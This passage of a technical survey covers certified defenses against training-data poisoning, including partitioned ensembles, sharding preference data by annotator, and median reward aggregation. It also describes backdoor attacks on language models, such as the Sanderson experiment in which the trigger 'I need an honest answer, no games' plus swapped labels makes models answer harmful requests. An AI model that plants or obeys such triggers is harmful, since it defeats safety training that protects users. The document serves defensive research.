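Suppose five models vote on three comparisons and the attacker can poison one model. Models 1, 2 and 3 form the majority on the first comparison, models 1, 4 and 5 on the second, and models 2, 3 and 4 on the third. Each vote is 3 to 2, so one poisoned model could overturn any of them, and a pointwise certificate guarantees none of them. But no model is in the majority on all three, so at least one answer survives whichever model the attacker poisons. The collective certificate guarantees this, though it cannot identify in advance which answer will survive.

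For larger ensembles, an integer program does this calculation. It has a variable $A_i$ for each of the $k$ models, equal to 1 if the attacker poisons that model and 0 otherwise:

$$\max_{A\in\{0,1\}^{k}} \; \sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{poisoning the chosen models can change the answer on } x\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}A_i\le r$$

The worst case takes exponential time to solve. Chen and colleagues therefore split large test sets into batches, find the worst attack on each batch and add up the damage. The total is never less than the damage one attack could do to the whole test set, so the guarantee remains valid.

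This calculation also exposed a weakness in ordinary bagging. Jia and colleagues' certificate describes an ideal vote over all possible samples, while Chen and colleagues certify the particular models that the defender trained, against an attacker who knows which items were used to train each model. In one experiment on Bank, a two-label dataset with 35,211 training items, they trained 20 models, each on a random 5% of the items. By chance, about ten items would land in six or more of those samples, so two well-chosen items can reach more than half of the models. With a budget of two, no answers were certified.

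Their remedy, hash bagging, assigns data to models by hashing instead of random sampling. One hash function splits the data into 20 disjoint shards. If the defender wants 40 models that each train on 5% of the data, a second hash function splits the whole dataset again. An inserted item then reaches exactly one model per hash function. On Bank, 20 such models had pointwise certificates for 9,009 of 10,000 test answers at a budget where random sampling had none. Doubling the number of models to 40 made little difference, because each item still reached 5% of the votes.

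The collective calculation helped most against small attacks. With 20 models and one inserted item, it raised the number of guaranteed answers on Bank from 9,599 to 9,718 and cut the number at risk by 30%. With five inserted items, the number at risk fell by less than 5%, because an attacker who can make more changes is more likely to find a combination that breaks most of the weak answers at once.

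Comparisons suit this method well because they have only two labels. The solver found the exact answer within 100 seconds on Bank and another two-label dataset, but it needed the batches for the ten-label image sets. A collective count is also useful when an ensemble judges thousands of response pairs and the developer cares more about the total number of errors than about any single one.

### Counting the flips each model can withstand

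All these certificates assume, as DPA does, that one poisoned item is enough to take over a base model. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' EnsembleCert instead calculates how many flips in each shard it would take to change that base model's vote. It then finds the set of votes that would change the ensemble's answer with the fewest flips in total.

With two options, combining the counts is simple. In the earlier vote of 14 to 6 for detergent, with ties going to detergent, the attacker has to turn five votes, so the ordinary radius is 4. If the five detergent models that are easiest to turn need 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 flips, the attacker needs 31 flips in total, and the certified radius is 30. If every model needed just one flip, the radius would be 4 again. EnsembleCert therefore never certifies less than the plain vote, provided each count is correct or too low.

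With more labels, the attacker has more ways to close the gap between cat and dog. Turning a cat vote into a dog vote closes it by two, while turning it into a frog vote closes it by only one but may take fewer flips. If a change to dog takes nine flips and a change to frog takes two, the attacker can close the gap by two with only four flips by turning two cat models to frog. Finding the combination that takes the fewest flips, with one choice per shard, is a form of the multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag by picking one item from each of several groups.

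Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the defender only needs to check whether dog could beat cat, and can ignore whether dog also beats every other label. If frog ended up ahead of dog, the attack would still have changed the answer, and the defender checks every possible rival anyway. Requiring dog to beat every label would make the problem much harder. Without that requirement, the time needed for each rival grows only with the square of the number of shards.

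The harder task is finding the flip count for each shard. Trying every set of flips would mean retraining the model each time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this by using networks whose layers are infinitely wide. In this limit, a trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel method, a simpler kind of model that weighs each training label by how closely its input is related to the new one. For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the prediction is

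$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,w_i(x)\Big)$$

For networks trained with squared error, the weights $w_i(x)$ depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change them. The same holds for networks trained with a soft-margin loss, the kind used in support vector machines, but only under strong enough regularization, a penalty that limits how closely a model fits its training data.

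Finding the count then takes only sorting and addition. Suppose five training labels contribute 4, 3, 3, 1 and −2 toward the current answer, for a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the first lowers the total to 1, and flipping one of the 3s as well lowers it to −5, which changes the answer. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first always changes the answer in the fewest flips, so this model's count is two. With three or more possible labels, finding the exact count for a chosen target label is too slow, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds that were nearly equal in their experiments.

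On CIFAR-10, strongly regularized models withstood a median of 219 flips with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. The 10-shard ensemble therefore achieved the 26.5% gain with a hundredth as many models. These medians cover only the test images that the ensemble classified correctly. The plain vote theorem cannot certify more than five flips with 10 shards, so nearly all of the 219 comes from the resistance of the individual models.

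More shards can still be better. With weak regularization, a few flips could change the vote of even a model trained on thousands of images, and the median radius rose almost in proportion to the number of shards. The 219 is also well below the 392 that SS-DPA reached with 1,000 shards. EnsembleCert's advantage is that it can certify hundreds of flips with only a few models.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also trained one infinitely wide network on all of CIFAR-10, without splitting the data, and certified its predictions on some test images against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's ensembles couldn't certify against more than 500 flips, half the number of shards. On several datasets, a single model had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. When the defender can calculate a model's resistance directly, splitting the data may weaken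 the guarantee.

Comparisons fit this method unusually well because they have two labels, which makes the flip counts exact, and because label flips are a realistic attack on them. The obstacle is that the exact counts are for base models that are infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used looser bounds on how much the flips could change the model's parameters during training. This still certified far more than the plain vote did, but they tested it only on a single linear layer over fixed image features, with few shards, because the calculation is slow. They note that such bounds can become useless within a few training steps.

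A developer could in principle freeze a language model and fit only a kernel method to its features, with each preference pair as an example labeled $+1$ or $-1$. The theory would then cover label flips, as long as the attacker had no influence on the features. But it would not cover inserted pairs, and the reward model would differ from one whose language model also learns from the comparisons. For fully fine-tuned language models, there is still no exact way to count the flips needed to change a base model's vote, so a certificate has to assume that one is enough.

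## Splitting preference data: what counts as one change

If a single poisoned item can take over a base model, the ensemble's strength depends on how many base models an attacker can reach. Suppose one change can reach at most $m$ shards. By Gosch and colleagues' version of the theorem, the ensemble's answer on $x$ survives $r$ changes if

$$r\,m \le \rho(x)$$

The defender sets $m$ by choosing what to hash. There is little to choose from in an image, but a preference pair has a prompt, two responses, a label and usually a person who supplied the label. The examples below use the simplest ensemble, in which each base model reads a new prompt with two responses and votes for the better response.

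### Flipped labels

Preference datasets usually store a comparison as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If the defender hashes the fields in that order, a label flip changes the hash because the two responses swap places. In the wool-rug example, the honest record might disappear from shard 7 and the false one appear in shard 12. Then $m$ is 2, and a vote with a radius of 4 withstands only two flips.

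The remedy is to sort the two responses alphabetically and leave out the label before hashing. The hash then depends only on the prompt and the unordered pair of responses, which a flip doesn't change. The pair stays in its shard, $m$ falls to 1, and the same vote withstands four flips. Levine and Feizi show that this also works when an item has several labels. If five annotators judged the same pair, all five judgments go to one shard, so flipping all of them counts as one change.

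Rankings need a coarser hash than single comparisons. A labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons, and hashing each one separately would spread them across about 17 of 20 shards. Hashing only the prompt keeps the whole ranking in one shard.

An attacker who can only flip labels can't change the texts, so the base models may share them, as in SS-DPA. The developer could train the starting model further on all the prompts and responses as plain text, then split the labels among the base models. But the texts must not reveal the labels. Developers who use DPO often begin by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Doing that with the whole dataset would expose every base model to every label, so one flipped label could affect all 20 base models.

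### Inserted and edited pairs

An inserted pair counts as one change unless the base models all train on a shared set of texts, as in SS-DPA. In that case, the pair's texts reach every base model. A developer worried about insertions has to give up the shared training or restrict it to texts from a trusted source.

Editing one preference pair can count as two changes, as it does for images. Adding Rando and Tramèr's secret word to a prompt changes the hash, so the pair usually moves to another shard and affects two base models. Hashing only the prompt keeps a pair in its shard when only the responses are edited, but it doesn't help when the prompt is edited.

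The table gives the largest number of shards, out of 20, that each attack can reach if the base models share no texts and the attacker can't alter the annotators' IDs.

| What the defender hashes | One label flip | One edited response | One edited prompt | One annotator with 500 comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole record, chosen response first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Prompt and sorted responses | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
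| Prompt alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Annotator ID | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column matters most, because anyone who supplies data regularly could poison more than a few items. In an experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a simulated user asked the model to flip a coin and state either a true or a false piece of financial news, then upvoted the false one. About 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect. Even when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false answer in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% without poisoning. One account could supply all 100. Since users also write their own prompts, assigning examples to shards by a hash of the prompt would scatter that account's examples across every shard.

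### Malicious annotators

A hypothetical example derived from the theorem shows how much the choice of hash matters. Suppose 40 annotators each judge 500 comparisons, and the developer splits the resulting 20,000 comparisons over 20 shards.

If the developer hashes by comparison, each shard gets about 25 comparisons from each annotator. The chance that a given annotator misses even one shard is less than one in a billion. A single malicious annotator can therefore corrupt all 20 base models, so $m$ is 20. The radius can't exceed 10, so even a unanimous vote has no guarantee against one malicious annotator.

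If the developer splits the data by annotator instead, each shard holds the work of two people, and a malicious annotator can corrupt only one vote. The earlier vote of 14 to 6, with its radius of 4, then withstands four malicious annotators, who control 2,000 comparisons, or 10% of the dataset. Even if they flip all 2,000 labels or rewrite the texts, they can corrupt at most four votes.

The vote does not withstand every set of 2,000 flips, because an intruder with access to the database could exceed the radius by flipping one label in each of five shards. It does withstand any four flips, whoever made them. Splitting by a hash of the prompt and responses would guarantee only the same four flips, so for a given vote, splitting by annotator does not weaken the guarantee.

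Hashing 40 people into 20 shards would distribute them unevenly, leaving two or three shards empty on average. A developer with a fixed roster can instead assign two people to each shard from a sorted list. This works if the attacker can only corrupt people already on the roster. If the attacker can add accounts, each new name may shift others to different shards, so the developer has to use hashing.

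The closest published precedent comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A certificate that holds up to a fixed number of poisoned examples is no use there, because one malicious device can poison any number of its own examples. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore groups clients by a hash of their user ID, which they can't change after registration, then trains one model per group and takes a vote. On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, or two per group on average, it certified 81% accuracy against 100 malicious clients. This result may not carry over to preferences, which, unlike handwritten digits, often have no right answer.

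*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) likewise counts fake users when certifying recommender systems, and lets each one submit any number of ratings. It assumes that the attacker can create only a limited number of accounts. The example of 40 annotators relies on the same assumption, since its guarantee covers four IDs and one person with five accounts can exceed that limit. The assumption is much safer for a developer who hires people under verified contracts than for one who collects votes from anonymous users.

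### Two people's taste

The drawback of splitting by annotator is that each base model learns the preferences of only two people. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. If the developer hashes by comparison, every base model learns from all 40 people, so nearly all the models should vote for the short answer. If the developer splits by annotator, both people in a shard prefer short answers 49% of the time, both prefer long ones 9% of the time, and they disagree 42% of the time. If the models trained on divided shards vote either way equally often, the expected vote is 14 to 6. Honest disagreement alone can therefore cut the radius from about 10 to 4. With a preference of 55% to 45%, the vote would be about 11 to 9 and would withstand only one malicious annotator.

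How often this happens depends on how much annotators disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators. If every comparison were equally contested, these rates would mean that about 84% and 76% of annotators took the majority side. The expected votes would be about 17 to 3 and 15 to 5, with radii of 7 and 5.

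Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with outside ones on 209 comparisons, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and chose opposite winners only 4.5% of the time. When annotators have no real preference but must pick a winner, their choices may largely average out over 500 comparisons, but consistent differences between people don't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction. For 18.6% of prompts, removing them reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. A shard with two such people would probably produce a base model that leans the same way.

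Larger shards would help, but the developer would have to hire more annotators or accept fewer votes. With ten shards of four people each, the radius can't exceed 5.

The developer also needs to know who made each judgment, which public datasets don't always record. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used MultiPref, which has annotator IDs, and HelpSteer2, which doesn't. For HelpSteer2, it used each annotation's index in place of an annotator ID. That may be enough to estimate reliability, but a certificate can't rely on it unless the same index always refers to the same person.

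Merging annotators' labels can also break the guarantee. If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority label, one person's judgment can affect a label that goes into another person's shard. To prevent this, the developer has to store the three judgments separately and send each to its own annotator's shard.

### Weighing annotators instead of confining them

Another way to deal with bad annotators is to learn whom to trust. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust weight $\alpha_j$ for each annotator $j$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

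$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)$$

Training adjusts each annotator's weight along with the rewards. An annotator who usually agrees with the learned rewards gets a positive weight, one who answers at random gets a weight near zero, and one who consistently prefers the worse option gets a negative weight, so the model learns from the reverse of their answers. In simulated robot-control tasks, this weighting kept performance close to that of a model with perfect information about the annotators.

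Weighting annotators by learned reliability works only if most of them are reliable, and it comes with no certificate. An attacker could also keep a positive weight by answering honestly except when a trigger appears. Combining the method with a partition is awkward. Weights learned from the whole dataset would let one annotator influence every base model, a problem similar to the one shared image preprocessing caused in DPA. Weights learned within a shard would be based on only two people, and if they disagree there is no majority to trust.

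Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider labelers who lie to pull the model toward their own preferences. They prove that one such labeler can make an existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy. In their example, the labeler pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and this exaggeration outweighs everyone else's honest answers.

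They also prove that removing every incentive to lie can greatly reduce labelers' average satisfaction. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, a training method that never rewards lying achieves at most $1/K$ of the best possible average satisfaction among $K$ labelers, or 2.5% with 40 labelers.

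Their own method leaves labelers a small incentive to lie. It estimates a separate reward function for each labeler, as a weighted sum of known features of the response. For each feature, it takes the median of the labelers' weights, so one labeler's extreme weight can't move the result far. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover the possible behaviors well and the policy can adjust each feature independently.

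Both the median and the vote keep each person's data separate until the last step, then combine the results in a way that resists a minority. But the median's guarantee limits what a self-interested labeler can gain, while a certificate guarantees that the answer won't change even if someone only wants to do damage. The median also depends on good estimates for each person. With 500 comparisons per person and the thousands of features inside a language model, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is greater than 1, so the bound is unlikely to be useful.

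### What the certificate takes as given

Partitioning limits the influence only of the data that is partitioned. Anything that all the base models share is the same on both sides of the theorem's comparison, so the certificate doesn't show whether it is safe.

Developers often have a language model label the comparisons instead of people. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* did this in one experiment, mainly with GPT-4. Because this AI judge labels everything, splitting by annotator would put the whole dataset into one shard. If the data is split another way, an attacker who can manipulate the judge can poison every shard. The developer could use a different judge for each shard, but judges built on the same underlying model may share its weaknesses.

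The company that runs the training can also be the attacker. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that uses a classifier to find the comparisons relevant to its goal, such as those meant to reduce harmful text, and flips their labels. Since the platform handles all the data, no choice of hash can limit its changes to a few partitions.

The prompts and responses matter even when every annotator is honest. *Alignment Tampering* points out that the compared responses often come from the very model in training. If that model's best answers share a certain bias, honest annotators will prefer those answers for their quality, and preference training will amplify the bias. All 20 shards would contain the same pattern, so the base models could agree on it unanimously.

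### A poisoned starting model

The starting model is the shared component that poses the most serious risk. Before preference training, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a model to imitate example answers. Sanderson and colleagues studied the effects of poisoning both stages.

The experiments used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The SFT data consisted of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. Poisoning a refusal example meant adding the trigger "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The preference data came from Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, and poisoning it meant adding the same trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected responses. The models were then tested on 250 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

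Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 in total) gave an attack success rate above 90% after SFT. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the rate to nearly zero in all four models. A developer who tested the model at that point would conclude that the backdoor was gone. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen3 when the preference data was also poisoned.

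| Poisoned refusal examples in SFT | Poisoned preference pairs in DPO | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|
| up to 4% (180 examples) | 0% | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% | 100% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the fourth row as splitting a 1.5% budget between the two stages. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so they don't really add up to one budget. If anything, the comparison understates the attacker's advantage, because 22 SFT examples replaced 0.5% of a much larger preference dataset. The final success rate rose modestly, from 92.8% to 100%, but the split attack also became effective earlier in training.

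The two stages depended on each other much more in RLHF with PPO. Poisoning either 5% of the reward model's comparisons or 2% of the refusal examples had almost no effect on its own. Doing both brought the backdoor back in the larger models, though the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. In Llama, about 22 poisoned SFT examples combined with 5% poisoned comparisons were enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful.

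The combined attack needs the same trigger in both stages. When two separate attackers used different triggers on Llama, each trigger had its own effect after DPO, and the trigger from the preference stage was far stronger. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect. Adding a round of clean DPO between SFT and PPO also largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and poisoned reward data could no longer revive it. When the attacker poisoned that DPO round, the backdoor survived into PPO.

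With the SFT poison, all 20 base models in a partitioned ensemble start with the same dormant backdoor. The theorem still holds, but the certificate now compares the result with that of an ensemble trained on clean preferences from the same poisoned starting model. Whether that ensemble is safe depends on whether each shard contains enough clean data to suppress the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues observed the suppression after training on an undivided dataset, and a twentieth of the data may not be enough. If it isn't, the base models could vote unanimously for the harmful response, giving it the largest possible certified radius.

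The choice of hash matters again beyond the certified radius. In the example with 20,000 comparisons, 1% poisoning is 200 pairs. Hashing by comparison would put about ten of them in each shard, so every base model would train on data with roughly the same 1% poisoning rate that revived the backdoor in the table. If one annotator supplied all 200, splitting by annotator would put them in a single shard, and the ensemble would lose one vote.

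The developer can extend the partition back to SFT. Let $S_i$ be the SFT data and $P_i$ the preference data in shard $i$, and let $\theta_0$ be the model before either stage. Each base model is then

$$f_i = \mathrm{Pref}\big(\mathrm{SFT}(\theta_0, S_i),\, P_i\big)$$

If each change stays within one shard, an attacker who makes $r_1$ changes to the SFT data and $r_2$ to the preference data can affect at most $r_1+r_2$ base models. Assigning both kinds of data to shards by supplier is better, because a supplier who poisons both stages then affects only one base model. But each model would learn to follow instructions from about 1,225 examples instead of 24,500, and all 20 models would still inherit any backdoor in $\theta_0$.

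## Voting on rewards: what survives when a policy is trained on the result

In RLHF, the natural base model is a reward model. The developer splits the preference data into shards, trains one reward model on each, and combines their outputs. The certificate holds while the reward models are used only to choose between given responses, but not once the developer trains another model on their scores.

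### Voting on a pair

Suppose each reward model scores two responses and votes for the one with the higher score. This is binary classification. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) also treats reward modeling this way, classifying on the difference between two rewards. DPA's proof doesn't depend on how a base model arrives at its vote, so the certificate applies here unchanged. A corrupted model has only one vote, however high a score it gives a harmful response.

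A developer could use such votes to check new labels or to compare two versions of an assistant, but the votes don't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose seven models rank three responses A, B, C, seven rank them B, C, A, and six rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 13 to 7, B beats C by 14 to 6, and C beats A by 13 to 7. Each result would hold even if two of the models were corrupted, yet every response loses to another. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, so the developer has to combine the models' scores instead of their votes.

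### Combining the scores

Scores from separate reward models may not be comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so one model might score the two rug responses 2 and −1 while another scores them 102 and 99. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a median or minimum of such scores is meaningless. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. A partitioned ensemble can apply this penalty to each model using only that model's shard. Adjusting the scores with averages from the whole dataset would let one poisoned pair affect every model.

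Suppose nine reward models score a response on a common scale, giving 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 3.1. The table shows how far an attacker who controls any two of the models can move the combined score.

| Combined score | No attack | Highest possible | Lowest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 2.0 | no limit | no limit |
| Minimum | 1.2 | 1.6 | no limit |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.86 | 2.25 | no limit |
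| Median | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

One corrupted model can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. If the model that gave 2.0 outputs 92 instead, the mean rises from 2 to 12.

One corrupted model can also push the minimum down without limit, but it can't raise the minimum above the lowest honest score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the minimum in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* because one model that doesn't overrate a response is enough to keep its combined score down. This protects against poisoning less than it seems to, because training depends on how responses compare. An attacker who can't raise the score for bleach can give detergent and every other safe answer a score of −1,000, so that bleach outscores them.

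Coste and colleagues also tested subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the mean, which penalizes responses on which the models disagree. One model's overestimate raises the mean linearly but the variance quadratically, so with $k$ models, one corrupted model can raise the result at most $1/(4\lambda(k-1))$ above the honest models' mean. For five models and $\lambda=0.5$, that is 0.125. A corrupted model can again lower the result without limit, so any single model can veto a response.

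Only the median limits the attacker in both directions. Seven of the nine clean scores are at or below 2.3. Two corrupted models can move at most two of them higher, which leaves five at or below 2.3, so the median can't exceed it. The same argument from the other end gives the lower limit of 1.6. In general, if $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(k)}$ are the clean scores, $k=2m+1$ is odd and the attacker corrupts $r\le m$ models, the new median satisfies

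$$s_{(m+1-r)} \;\le\; \text{new median} \;\le\; s_{(m+1+r)}$$

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses this property to turn voting certificates into certificates for numerical predictions. Each model in effect votes on whether its own prediction is below some limit, and certifying that a majority will still vote yes certifies that the median stays below that limit. Similarly, with an odd number of models and no tied scores, the majority prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ exactly when the median of the differences $r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)$ is positive.

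Using the median may reduce quality only slightly when there is no attack. Eisenstein and colleagues tried several ways of combining five reward models and found mostly small differences in quality, with the mean usually at or near the top. But the median's guarantee is weaker than a vote's, because an attack can move the median anywhere within its range but can't change a certified vote.

### Choosing among fixed candidates

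Best-of-$n$ sampling is one way to use reward models without further training. A language model proposes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the reward models pick one. DPA's theorem directly implies a certificate for this choice.

The proposing model must never have trained on the preference data, and the developer must fix its random seed, so that the $n$ candidates stay the same whatever the attacker does to the comparisons. Each reward model votes for the candidate it scores highest. This is classification with $n$ labels, so the certified radius is again half the lead over the runner-up, with the usual adjustment for ties. If 11 of 20 models choose one candidate, four choose another and the other five spread their votes across other candidates, corrupting three models doesn't change the text the user receives.

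This guarantee applies to complete responses of any length, but it covers only the choice among candidates. If every candidate is harmful, the certified answer is harmful too. This could happen if poisoned fine-tuning data put a backdoor in the model that proposes the candidates.

Similar candidates can also split the vote. Suppose two candidates recommend detergent in slightly different words and a third recommends bleach. If 14 of 20 models prefer either detergent answer to bleach, their votes may split seven and seven, with six for bleach. Two corrupted models are then enough to make bleach win. Run-off voting helps because bleach has to beat one of the detergent answers head to head in the second round. It would lose that contest 14 to 6, so the attacker needs to corrupt at least four models.

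Split votes will probably be common. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models trained on the same comparisons, but built on different pretraining runs, chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Models trained on separate shards would probably disagree at least as often if their pretraining also differed, but they should be more alike if they share a starting model.

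Best-of-$n$ is also limited by what the proposing model already tends to write. Its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates. Coste and colleagues reached 8.4 by using up to 12,500 candidates, but generating and scoring them for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. Fewer candidates can still help. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization tests, the candidate chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five raised this to 90%.

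### Training a policy on the ensemble's labels

Generating many candidates for every prompt is slow, so a developer would usually prefer to train a single policy on the ensemble's judgments. The simplest way is to have the ensemble label a fixed set of response pairs and then train the policy on them with DPO. If every label has a radius of at least $r$, corrupting $r$ models changes none of the labels. Deterministic training then produces the same policy, so the guarantee covers all of that policy's outputs.

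The policy's radius is the smallest radius of any label it trains on, and among thousands of pairs, some votes will almost certainly split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. Dropping the close votes doesn't solve this, because an attacker can still change the training set by pushing a pair across whatever cutoff the developer chooses.

A collective certificate can limit how many labels change at once, but even one changed label can affect every parameter of the policy. The developer could split the newly labeled pairs into shards and hold a second vote, though this would require a very large ensemble. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on the Bank dataset, one inserted item put 282 of 10,000 answers at risk under the collective certificate. With that many changed labels, the second ensemble would need at least 564 shards to withstand a single poisoned item.

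*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated learning system with much the same structure. The method, FedBiscuit, groups users with similar tastes into clusters and trains a model for each cluster to pick the better of two responses. An odd number of these models then label new pairs by majority vote, and DPO trains one policy on the labels. DPA's theorem doesn't apply, though, because the method regroups users during training, so one person can influence several of the voting models. The grouping also depends on how well each model fits each user's data, which a malicious user can manipulate.

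### Training a policy by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the responses aren't fixed in advance. Suppose the developer fixes all the random seeds and gives the policy a reward of 1 when the ensemble prefers its response to a fixed reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The first batch of responses comes from the starting model, so poisoned comparisons can't affect it. If the attack changes none of that batch's rewards, the policy gets the same update as it would without the attack and writes the same second batch. The same reasoning applies to each later batch until training ends.

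A single changed reward can break this chain. The policy then gets different parameters and may write different responses, which the ensemble never voted on in the clean run. The whole run's radius is therefore the smallest radius of any vote in it. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps. With 64 responses per step, a run of that length would need 192,000 votes, and one near-tie would leave the policy without a certificate.

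The median score is a worse reward for this purpose. The attacker can move it slightly without changing any verdict, so even the first update may differ.

Training also tends to find the responses on which an attacker has the most influence. In the earlier example, two corrupted models could raise the median by only 0.3 because the honest models roughly agreed. For a strange response on which the honest models disagree widely, the median might be −1 and the seventh score 3, so the same two corrupted models could raise the median by 4. Training the policy to maximize reward will favor the strange response.

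Reward models disagree more as training proceeds, even without an attack. Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly sampled five summaries per document during RLHF on a summarization task and compared how different reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike over time, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

The KL penalty does limit the damage in theory. Suppose an attack changes the combined reward of every possible response by at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case, it raises one response's reward by $\epsilon$ and lowers all the others by $\epsilon$. Since the best policy weights each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, this multiplies the odds of that response by

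$$e^{2\epsilon/\beta}$$

With $\epsilon=0.3$, the probability of a harmful response could rise from 0.1% to 0.18% if $\beta=1$, or to 29% if $\beta=0.1$. Coste and colleagues' best PPO runs used penalties of 0.1 or less. The bound assumes that training finds the best policy exactly and that $\epsilon$ holds for every response the policy could write, which is too many to check.

### COPA: letting the policies vote

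*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by voting over policies instead of rewards. It was the first method to certify policies against poisoning in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded experience without trying actions itself. The dataset consists of trajectories, each recording the states, actions and rewards in one episode of a game or task.

COPA assigns each trajectory to a shard by a hash. For Atari games, the hash adds up the pixel values in every frame. COPA then trains a complete policy on each shard, and the policies vote on the next action at every step. Because no later model trains on the result, a poisoned trajectory can affect only one vote at each step.

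COPA's first certificate covers the action in a single state. It is DPA's theorem with actions in place of labels, and replacing a trajectory counts as two changes. With 50 policies, the highest possible radius is 25. The average radius over a game was about 17 in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, but only 2.1 to 2.4 in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. In Highway, a driving simulation, it was 6.5 to 8.0. The right action in Freeway is usually to move forward, so the policies mostly agree. COPA can also add up votes from the last few steps, which helped in Freeway but often hurt in the other two, where the right action changes quickly.

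A certificate for one state is useful only if the policy reaches that state, and an attacker who changes an early action may change which states follow. COPA's second certificate therefore gives a lower bound on the total reward for the episode. At each step, it works out which actions an attacker with a given budget could force. Suppose 30 of 50 policies vote to move forward, 13 to wait and seven to go back. An attacker who can change up to eight votes can't alter the action. Changing nine could make waiting win, and changing 12 could make going back win. COPA follows every action the attacker could force to the next state, repeats the calculation there, and uses the lowest total reward of any path as the bound.

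This requires an environment in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The number of paths can also grow exponentially, so Wu and colleagues certified only the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. Even without poisoning, 50 policies trained with a standard algorithm scored only four points in Freeway and two in Breakout over those steps.

The method's effect on ordinary play varied by game. With the same algorithm, the vote of 50 policies scored 10.95 in Freeway, against 12.00 for a single policy trained on all the data. The scores were nearly equal in Highway. In Breakout, the vote averaged 60 points and the single policy averaged 98, with large differences between runs. The certified budgets were also tiny relative to the data. Even a radius of 25 is only 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset.

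Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later replaced voting with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much a few changed items can affect the probability of any outcome. The limit still applies after any further processing of the trained model. Liu and colleagues could therefore bound a policy's average reward over whole games, even in random environments, though only with 99.9% confidence.

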